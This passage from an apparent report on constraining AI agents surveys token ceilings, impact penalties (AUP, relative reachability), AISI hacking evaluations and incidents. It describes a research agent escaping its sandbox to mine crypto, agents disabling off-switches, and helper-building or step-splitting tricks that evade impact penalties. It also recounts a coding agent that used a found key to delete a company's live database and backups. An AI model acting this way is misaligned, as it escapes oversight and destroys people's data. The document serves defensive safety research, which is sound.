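In the ROME case, the firewall was outside the agents' sandboxes, out of their reach, and it continued to report violations over several runs. But *Let It Flow* warns that the connection the agent opened from inside could get around filters on incoming traffic. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers tightened the model's restrictions afterwards. They also created training examples in which an agent meets a similar temptation and acts safely.

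The team could tell from the firewall that something was wrong, but they needed the agent's logs to trace the traffic to particular episodes. *Let It Flow* lists log manipulation among the behaviours an agent should be trained to avoid. An operator can also store the logs on a separate machine where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them.

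## Impact measures: a budget for change in the world

An agent can do great harm while using few resources. Deleting the only copy of a company's accounts takes one short command and a few dozen tokens, so no practical limit on resource use would prevent it. An impact measure quantifies how much an agent changes the world, or its own power over the world, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. A limit on that measure would apply however the agent caused the change, whether it used tokens, rented servers or a stolen access key.

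In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the aim as an agent that does its task and nothing else, much like Yudkowsky's car-painting AI. They add that low impact has proved hard to define formally.

### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an AI that tries to maximise

U = u − μR.

Here u is how well the AI does its task, R is a penalty for its impact, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. Only the task score has a maximum, so a large enough impact always outweighs success at the task. The hope was that this would make even a carelessly stated goal safe. For example, an AI told to make paperclips would make a few more and leave everything else alone.

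Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. Comparing against it is difficult because every action changes the future in countless small ways, so they count only changes that the AI can predict. If the AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter who then decides a very close election, they would still call that low impact, because nobody could have foreseen the result.

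One of their definitions, "twenty billion questions", describes the world by a huge number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how likely each combination of facts is if the AI is on and if it is off, and R is the largest difference between the two estimates for any combination. This is like a budget with billions of measures, so varied that the AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. An AI that already controlled the world could set every fact to its expected value, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

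Setting μ is risky. The obvious method is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe range in between.

Several low-impact AIs can also have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using this to deflect an asteroid with a laser. One AI calculates the horizontal aim and another the vertical, and each evaluates its own impact as if the other were switched off. Under that assumption the laser would miss, so each AI's answer counts as harmless. Two agents could cause harm in the same way without either being penalized for it.

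### Keeping options open

Later proposals measure impact by the options an agent removes or creates. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that could reach its destination sooner by walking into a vase. Breaking the vase is irreversible, but so is breaking eggs for an omelette, so a ban on irreversible actions would rule out both. A penalty can discourage the agent from breaking the vase, which saves only a little time, and still allow it to break the eggs, which the omelette requires.

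Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world:

(1/n) × Σ max(r(b, x) − r(s, x), 0).

The sum runs over all n possible states x. The current state is s, the baseline state is b, and r(s, x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediate). If a room has ten possible arrangements and four of them need an intact vase, breaking the vase reduces four of the ten values from 1 to 0 (ignoring travel time), for a penalty of 0.4. A simpler measure, which depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

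Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for an action as

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|.

Here s is the current state, a is the action under consideration, and no-op means doing nothing. Each i is an auxiliary goal, which the designer adds only to measure impact. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as it could. The vertical bars give the size of the difference regardless of its sign, and Σᵢ adds up these differences over all the auxiliary goals.

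Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. After doing nothing, the agent could earn 10 on the first and 8 on the second, and after a given action it could earn 10 and 3. The penalty is |10 − 10| + |3 − 8| = 5. An action that left it able to earn 10 and 13 would also have a penalty of 5, because AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue other goals, partly to discourage it from disabling its off-switch. An agent that expects to be shut down could earn no reward afterwards, so disabling the switch makes it better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would miss this. Money and computing power also help with almost any goal, so in principle AUP would penalise an agent for renting many servers, even if the designer never thought of servers. AUP is therefore a candidate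 for the catch-all measure that a list of resource ceilings lacks.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people care about. Turner and colleagues chose theirs at random. They reasoned that breaking a factory's equipment hampers a wide range of goals, so protecting arbitrary goals will often protect the right one too.

### A price on impact or a fixed allowance

In *Conservative Agency*, the agent maximises its ordinary reward minus

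λ × Penalty / Scale,

where λ is a weight and Scale is the total the agent could earn on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. In the example, Scale is 10 + 8 = 18. With the paper's usual λ of 0.67, the action costs 0.67 × 5/18, or about 0.19. The agent would take it for a reward of 1 but not for a reward of 0.1.

The weight therefore sets a penalty that the agent will accept if the reward is large enough. An action that left the agent unable to earn anything on either goal would incur a penalty of only 0.67, so the agent would take it for a reward of 100.

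An earlier version of AUP comes closer to a ceiling. Turner published it in 2018, writing as TurnTrout, in *towards a new impact measure*. Success at the task is worth at most 1. The unit of impact is the penalty for some tiny action, such as making one paperclip, and the designer allows N units. The agent subtracts

total penalty / (N × unit)

from its task score. A plan that used more than the whole allowance would lose more than 1, which is more than the task could ever be worth, so the agent would rather do nothing.

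In one of Turner's examples, N is 1 and the unit is 0.5. An agent in a row of three squares has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 when the agent is in a particular square. The agent thinks there is a 95% chance that a person will shut it down. If the person would do so, disabling the switch raises all three values from 0 to 1, so the expected change, averaged over the three goals, is 0.95. Dividing by 0.5 gives a deduction of 1.9, and the agent leaves the switch alone.

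Turner suggested starting with a small allowance and raising it only until the agent became useful, but conceded that people might be tempted to raise it further.

Even a fixed allowance differs from the ceilings in a resource budget, because the agent calculates its own impact and nothing outside it enforces the limit. If the agent's model of the world is wrong, its calculation is wrong too. An AI might also modify the part of itself that estimates the penalty, which Armstrong and Levinstein listed as an unsolved problem.

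### Choosing the baseline

A poor choice of baseline can make an agent cause harm to avoid a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the agent has to reach a goal square while a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible. An agent penalized for changes from the starting state took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

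Comparing with a world where the agent never acted solves this, because the person eats the sushi in that world too. But it causes a different problem when the agent does something useful. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as impact at every later step. The agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

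The stepwise inaction baseline fixes this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized for the rescue only once and has no reason to undo it.

However, looking only one step ahead can miss delayed effects. Suppose an auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, each step counts for 0.996 as much as the one before, and the agent has two chances to disable its off-switch. If it disables the switch immediately, it can earn 250. If it waits, it can still disable the switch on the next step and earn 249. The penalty is only the difference of 1, although staying on is worth about 250 more than being shut down. To correct this, the agent can simulate doing nothing for several more steps after each choice and then compare the results.

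Doing nothing isn't always safe either. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent measured against this default would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but someone has to define it for each task.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. The agent had 20 steps to reach a goal or, in one case, save a vase. It first learned the values of 30 random auxiliary goals in 6,000 practice rounds, then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world.

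| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Saving a vase and then putting it back | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

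AUP also failed some tests when the researchers changed its design. It put the vase back when the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, and it disabled the switch when only losses of ability were penalized. The researchers expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized gains. The table is therefore better evidence for using that baseline and penalizing gains than for measuring goals instead of states.

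### A larger test

Each of these worlds had at most a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns. Other patterns, made of green cells, are easy to disturb, and disturbing them does not change the reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. *SafeLife 1.0* says that relative reachability and AUP need more research before they can work in large, changing worlds.

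In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) made AUP work there with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to maximize that number. The researchers compared the resulting agent with one trained by the same method without a penalty.

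| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP can work without a list of side effects, but its results varied considerably. Side effects fell most on the only task the researchers had used to tune the settings, and in a second series of runs on that task, just over half of them remained. The researchers also tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained in. Adding more auxiliary goals didn't help as it had in the gridworlds, and at high values of λ the agent stopped moving.

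### Splitting a change into small steps

An agent could easily evade a limit on each action by splitting a large change into smaller ones. With a penalty limit of 5 per action, it could make a change of 50 in ten actions. Applying the limit to the total penalty for the whole task prevents this. Penalties are never negative, so a later action can't cancel the penalty for an earlier one.

The running total also has to include past actions. Turner describes a button that uses a tenth of the allowance per press and is worth half of the maximum score if it works. An agent that considered only future penalties might never plan more than a few presses at a time, but it could keep pressing forever if the button kept failing. The 2018 version therefore subtracts past penalties as well, and restores the allowance only after a long period, such as a hundred years.

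The penalty in *Conservative Agency* has a related weakness, because it is divided by the agent's current ability. If an agent doubles what it could earn on the auxiliary goals from 50 to 100 in a single action, the scaled penalty is 50/50 = 1. If it does so in five steps of 10, the total is 10/50 + 10/60 + 10/70 + 10/80 + 10/90, or about 0.75, so growing gradually brings a smaller penalty. The 2018 version avoids this by dividing by the smallest unit it has measured so far, which can't grow with the agent.

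Turner also saw that an agent might delay an impact until the period had ended, or arrange in advance for something else to offset a later penalty. The suggested remedy was to also forbid any action that didn't make the task more achievable than doing nothing would. This rule would still allow the agent to build a helper to do the task.

### The agent that builds a helper

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so a powerful helper adds nothing to the penalty if the agent's own ability stays the same. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent could exploit this. In the earlier example, the agent could earn 10 and 8 on its auxiliary goals. If it builds a helper and can still earn exactly 10 and 8, the penalty is 0, even if the helper could earn 500 on each.

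Armstrong's example is a gridworld in which the agent's goal is to press a blue button, and its impact depends on how soon it could reach a red one. The agent builds a robot from spare parts, programs it to wait two turns and then act without restriction, and attaches its legs last. None of these steps changes how quickly the agent itself could reach the red button, so there is no penalty. From then on the agent does nothing, which the stepwise baseline never penalises, and the robot is free to act.

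Looking further ahead doesn't always solve the problem. If the penalty is based on an imagined future in which the agent follows a particular plan, the agent can program the helper to behave well only when it sees the agent following that plan. This fails if the imagined plan is to do nothing, because the agent is really doing nothing too and the helper can't tell the difference. But the comparison then works much like the baseline in which the agent never acted, which the helper can also partly evade. The helper may have to avoid pressing the red button, but it can still acquire the power to press it.

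Armstrong found that penalties for losing ability mostly remain effective, but those for gaining it mostly do not. AUP is therefore affected more than relative reachability, which was designed to keep states reachable, not to limit power. An *Appendix* to the argument adds that a powerful helper has many ways to keep the agent's expected rewards steady.

An agent may not need a separate helper. Since the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, the agent can reduce it by restricting its own choices. If it made itself unable to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without ever becoming able to press it.

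In a resource budget, this would be a failure of attribution, because the helper's power isn't charged to the agent that built it. Sub-agents can't escape a consumable budget if every dollar they spend also counts against their parent. But power can't be divided up like money, because a helper can gain it without the agent losing any.

One reply is that a real agent would find this difficult, because the helper would have to keep the agent's ability steady on every auxiliary goal at once, and building it would use up resources. Armstrong agrees that the constraints are demanding but expects a capable agent to satisfy many of them. The helper only has to reduce the penalty.

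In the discussion of the post, one reader argued that a robust measure would need detailed rules about who is responsible for whom, as the law has for parents and children. Another answered that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction. The SafeLife results support the claim that simple measures work in complex environments, but the experiments didn't test whether an agent would build a helper.

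A few days later, Turner suggested instead penalizing very capable agents for becoming better able to achieve their main goal. This would make it harder to hide a helper that worked on that goal. Opinion on the whole approach remained divided. A later reviewer of TurnTrout's 2018 post wrote that it had made more progress than they had thought possible, but described Turner's own review as negative.

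### Impact measures for language-model agents

None of these experiments used a language model. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) concludes that existing impact measures work only in fairly simple settings, because using them requires observing the state of the world. An agent working on the internet can't see most of what it affects.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts AUP to agents that can't see everything by calculating the penalty from what the agent believes about the world. Low impact is the fourth of five objectives, after deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, and ahead of the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify a breach of the objectives above it, which solves the problem of a large enough reward outweighing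 the impact penalty. Nayebi proves that if the agent has learned each objective accurately enough, the chance of a violation is bounded, even for agents that create other agents. The proof doesn't show how to achieve that accuracy in a real system.

The closest anyone seems to have come to using AUP on a language-model agent is Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep the form of the penalty but replace the agent's ability to achieve goals with scores from other language models, called overseers. If qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for an action and a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

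Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The weight λ also changes as the agent works. After each action it increases by

η × (loss − α),

where loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of violations the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.1 and a target of 10%, each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each safe action lowers it by 0.01. The operator no longer has to guess the right weight, which had worried Armstrong and Levinstein.

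Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games in which people had labelled the unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for qualities such as honesty and fairness. These are the averages for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
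| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, violations fell by about 40% with no loss of reward. On coding tasks, the rate of harmful results also stayed close to the target, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did without oversight.

The method limits the rate of violations but not the total. Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for very rare disasters, since λ rises only after something has gone wrong. The method also measures how differently the overseers rate an action from the default, which may have little to do with how much the action changes the world. It would still penalize an action that every overseer considered better than the default.

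Other researchers measure power or side effects in language-model agents without limiting them. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses records of an agent's behaviour to estimate its empowerment, which is how much its actions determine what happens next. A cap on empowerment would also have gaps, because, as Krakovna and colleagues note, an agent's empowerment could stay the same if it destroyed one set of options and created an equally large one.

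*HarvestBench* (2026) tests how much a model will give up to avoid killing animals while it does a farming task. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. In AUP's terms, the models already apply some penalty to side effects, but the penalty depends on which animals are harmed.

In practice, developers use simpler controls. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse and another that gives each tool call only the permissions it needs. A common standard for connecting tools to agents lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive. An operator could cap calls to tools labeled destructive, but the labels are advisory, so the cap would miss calls to a destructive tool that was mislabeled.

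### Impact as a catch-all measure

Impact can't yet fill this role in an agent's budget. Counting an agent's spending requires no knowledge of its plans, but calculating an AUP penalty requires predicting what the agent could achieve after each possible action. In the gridworlds, the researchers gave the agent a perfect model of its surroundings. For an agent with access to email and a company's databases, the calculation would have to rely on the agent's own predictions, which it may get wrong or distort, or on assessments from other models, which it may be able to mislead.

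Even a perfectly calculated penalty would miss some kinds of harm, because AUP treats the agent's ability to achieve goals as a stand-in for people's ability to achieve theirs. If an agent published somebody's medical records, it could still pursue its auxiliary goals as well as before, and the penalty might be close to zero. AUP would also penalize an agent for becoming more capable by learning to use a better programming tool, even though this harmed nobody.

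An operator can still count particular kinds of change, such as records deleted or payments sent, where they pass through a mediated interface, as in Zhu and Wang's design. These counts don't require predicting the future, but each covers only one kind of change, so an agent may be able to cause the same harm through an action the operator didn't think to count.

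## What a token ceiling does to capability and to harm

A token ceiling reduces what an agent can do, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has good evidence on how much. The ceiling may not reduce harm by as much, because some of the worst things an agent can do take very little work. Operators who cap tokens, which are much easier to count than impact, usually assume that an agent that can do less work can also do less harm.

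### Attacks on a simulated network

AISI's simulation "The Last Ones" imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking full control of the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), AISI let agents use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

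No model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A ceiling of 10 million would therefore have stopped every model from finishing the attack, but not from completing its early steps. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts a month after the first test.

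*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines how scores rose as agents used more tokens, up to a limit of 50 million. It covers five models on The Last Ones and ten models on 71 shorter hacking exercises. All ten models were still improving at the limit on the shorter exercises, as were three of the five on The Last Ones. The other two had stopped improving, the oldest model at a low score and the newest at a high one.

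They also tested six models on five other benchmarks, comparing the budget evaluators typically allow with a much larger one. The totals included hidden reasoning tokens.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
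| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems.

A tight ceiling removes little useful capability when the agent's proper job is small. An agent that only answers medical questions does almost as well with 16,000 tokens as with 10 million, and 16,000 is far too few for a long attack. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A software agent is harder to contain this way. Evaluators typically allow up to 16 million tokens for one repair on SWE-Bench Pro, which is more than half of what the simulated attack needed.

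The ceiling should also cover the whole job, since an agent with a per-session limit can start another session. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a budget among several fresh attempts helped least on tasks where the agent had to build on its earlier changes. But an agent that saved notes from one session to the next might lose little by restarting.

### Why halving a ceiling does little

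In AISI's hacking exercises, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. Halving the ceiling from 50 million to 25 million would therefore lower the success rate only from 30% to about 25%.

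Some tasks do need a large budget. About 8% of the exercises in that study were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. But attempts with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a $100 spending cap would not have stopped any of them.

These results come from agents that AISI told to attack. The simulated network had no defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. An agent that had to avoid detection on a real network might need more tokens, or might fail however many it had.

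### How fast a fixed ceiling loosens

Newer models can do more with the same number of tokens. AISI tracks this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. With a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, the horizon on hacking exercises has doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024. If it starts at H₀, then after t months it is

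H₀ × 2^(t/4.7).

AISI puts the horizon of the best models at roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. If the trend continues, the horizon will grow almost sixfold a year, and the same budget will be enough for 12-hour tasks after one year and 69-hour tasks after two.

The operator could lower the ceiling to compensate, but the cuts would have to be severe. Raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the horizon only sevenfold, from about two hours to 14. If the same relation holds for smaller budgets, keeping the horizon at two hours would mean dividing the ceiling by about 15 each year. After one year, the agent would have about 160,000 tokens for all its work, including useful tasks.

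The trend is uncertain. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An operator relying on that figure would have expected the horizon to grow less than threefold in a year. Two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have since exceeded even the faster trend. AISI reports that with only 2.5 million tokens, both succeeded almost every time on its longest exercises, which take a person up to 12 hours.

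A low ceiling does slow this growth. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

A dollar limit also loosens over time, because the same capability gets cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. At that rate, $5 buys what $25 to $50 bought a year earlier. The estimate already accounts for changes in how many tokens models use, so it shouldn't be multiplied by AISI's figure. After excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between providers, they attributed a threefold fall each year to better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for that rate on one of the benchmarks,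 and cautions that the rate is based on a small group of models over a short period.

The same price data provide the best argument for a fixed spending limit. The cost of running the most capable models rose three- to 18-fold a year because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant, scores on a test of graduate-level science questions improved about half as fast. A fixed limit would therefore have blocked about half of an agent's progress on that test, but much less of its progress on mathematics and software tests.

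By December 2026, a small budget was enough to attack a much better protected network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved its hardest simulation in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. The quickest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave them a head start.

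Agents are also taking on much longer software tasks. The evaluator METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3. These lengths measure how much agents can do without accounting for how many tokens they use.

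*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. This helps developers produce better models sooner, but it doesn't change what an existing model can do with 2.5 million tokens. It affects an agent's budget directly only if the agent trains its own models, as some agents did in Sonthalia and colleagues' labeling experiment. Even then, the agent would probably gain little, because most of the past improvement came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, and an agent with one graphics processor works at a very small scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 6,930-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale.

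### The request that deleted a database

In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), a login detail didn't match, and the agent looked for a workaround instead of asking for help. It found an access key in an unrelated file.

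The agent used the key to send one request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The request deleted the live database and its backups. "It took 9 seconds," the founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reported that Railway's chief executive later helped to restore data and that a full reconstruction would take weeks.

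The request had to contain a web address, the access key, the name of the operation and an identifier for the data. That is perhaps 500 characters, or roughly 125 tokens at about four characters per token. A ceiling of 2.5 million tokens would have let the agent write the request 20,000 times. The agent may have used tens of thousands more tokens to read files and investigate the error, but almost any coding job uses that many.

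No other ceiling would have helped. The agent made one call, which took seconds and cost almost nothing. Any limit low enough to block that call would also have stopped the agent from starting its task.

Permissions could have prevented the deletion, but only if they had covered more than the tools the operator meant the agent to use. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* summarises the gaps Crane criticised: the access key worked outside the staging environment, Railway deleted the data without asking for confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live database.

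An operator therefore has to control every key the agent can find, as well as the ones it receives. A key for staging should not work on live data, and the agent should not be able to delete backups. For actions that can't be undone, someone other than the agent should approve the request, or the host should keep the data for a few days after a deletion. Instructions are not a substitute for these controls. The agent said afterwards that it had broken its rules by guessing instead of checking. A model's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the rules plainly didn't stop it.

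### Harm that grows with volume

Ceilings work much better against harm that builds up with repetition, such as spam, runaway bills, password guessing and the copying of large amounts of data. If each repetition uses a tokens and does h harm, a ceiling of B tokens limits the total harm to

h × B/a.

If an agent uses 500 tokens to write each spam message, a ceiling of a million tokens allows 2,000 messages, and halving the ceiling prevents 1,000 of them. The token ceiling doesn't limit messages sent by a script, so the operator should also cap the number of messages.

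If a single action does all the harm, lowering the token ceiling makes no difference until the agent has too few tokens to take that action. Copying data can do harm gradually or all at once. A limit on outgoing data would slow an agent copying ten million customer records, but it wouldn't stop one from sending out a 20-character password.

An attack like the one in The Last Ones takes a lot of work before it does its worst damage, so a token ceiling can stop it partway. The amount of work depends on what the agent can already access. The PocketOS agent didn't have to break into anything, because a file contained a working key. A ceiling of 10 million tokens would have prevented every complete attack in AISI's simulation, but it doesn't protect against an agent that can find an administrator's key.

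### What tight ceilings cost

A tight ceiling also stops useful work, and it can make the work that gets finished more expensive. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI, suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 5% of runs succeed with a $2 ceiling and 50% succeed with a $10 ceiling. If every run uses its full allowance, each success costs $40 under the lower ceiling and $20 under the higher one. Raising the ceiling further eventually increases the cost per success, because the extra money goes to runs that have already failed.

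An agent that stops suddenly may also leave a job in a worse state than before it started, for example with only half of a company's records moved to a new system. Like the Telescript shopping agent, it needs a reserve, in this case to finish or undo its work.

Agents would manage a budget better if they could tell how much they still needed. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether five models could estimate this on four kinds of task: solving a box-pushing puzzle, searching for information, repairing software and running a warehouse. The researchers recorded each run with no budget limit, then showed the same model its progress up to each turn. The model had to give a range for how much more it would need or say that the task was impossible.

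All five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, on every kind of task. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task achievable more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Success at a task didn't guarantee accurate estimates of the budget it required. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate on search tasks, 75.8%, but its estimated ranges contained the actual amount only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

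An operator should therefore not let an agent's own estimate set its token ceiling. The agent's warnings are more useful. When Lin and colleagues stopped runs as soon as the model flagged the task as impossible, they saved 28% to 64% of the tokens that failed runs would have used. The success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Software can also show the agent its remaining budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a tracker that tells the agent, at every step, how many calls to each tool it has used and how many it has left. The tracker also advises the agent on how to use its tools at different budget levels. This information is meant to help a model adjust its plans without extra training. Runs by Sonthalia and colleagues showed that a hard ceiling is still necessary.

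An agent that sees its budget running out might also cut corners, for instance by skipping tests and reporting the job as done. Lin and colleagues' experiment could not detect this, because the models were only estimating the cost of runs that had already ended. Sonthalia and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They repeated the 21 runs that had hit the ceiling and let the agents continue past it. Some agents did much better, but 47 of the 60 results were still clearly worse than the same model's item-by-item labeling, compared with 48 before.

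Running out of tokens was therefore not the main reason for the poor work, although the agents may still have chosen methods that used fewer tokens because they knew about the budget. An operator can catch skipped checks by running the tests separately from the agent, on a different budget.

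## What the cases have in common and which measures an agent's budget needs

Many of the limits in the nine cases held. Containers stayed within their processor quotas, Ethereum blocks stayed within the gas limit, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed very few tokens to do it. The problems came from work or harm that the meters missed, attributed to someone else, weighted wrongly or recorded too late.

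| Case | What the limit counted | How it failed | Repair | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux control groups | A container's own use of processor, memory and disk | The kernel and system services did work for the container and charged other groups | Charge the group that caused the work | A build server compiles the agent's code on the company's account |
| Kernel objects | Processor time, memory, disk traffic, processes | One container used up a shared table, such as open files | Separate ceilings or separate kernels | An agent opens so many files that its monitor can't open any |
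| Cloud billing | Billed time, transfers and accounts | Customers moved use to what was free or unrecorded | Better sampling, fuller billing, minimum charges | An agent works through free trial accounts |
| Ethereum gas | A weighted sum of all operations | Some prices were far below the real cost | New prices and separate limits | A budget in "credits" relies on old conversion rates |
| AI agent overruns | Rounds of work, or money already spent | Software learned the cost after paying | Reserve the maximum first, and add a cap at the provider | One long reply costs more than the agent has left |
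| Sub-agents | Each agent's own use | Every sub-agent brought a new allowance, or a refund came too early | One grant for the whole group | Ten helpers each spend up to the parent's limit |
| Research agents | Running time | Processes and storage had no limit, and a GPU total could not reveal mining | Limits out of the agent's reach, and blocked destinations | An agent raises its own timeout |
| Impact measures | Changes in the agent's own abilities | A helper's power did not count | No full repair; count particular actions | An agent leaves behind a script with wide permissions |
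| Token ceilings | Tokens | One short request did all the harm | Permissions and approval | An agent finds a key and deletes live data |

### Accidents, attackers and open systems

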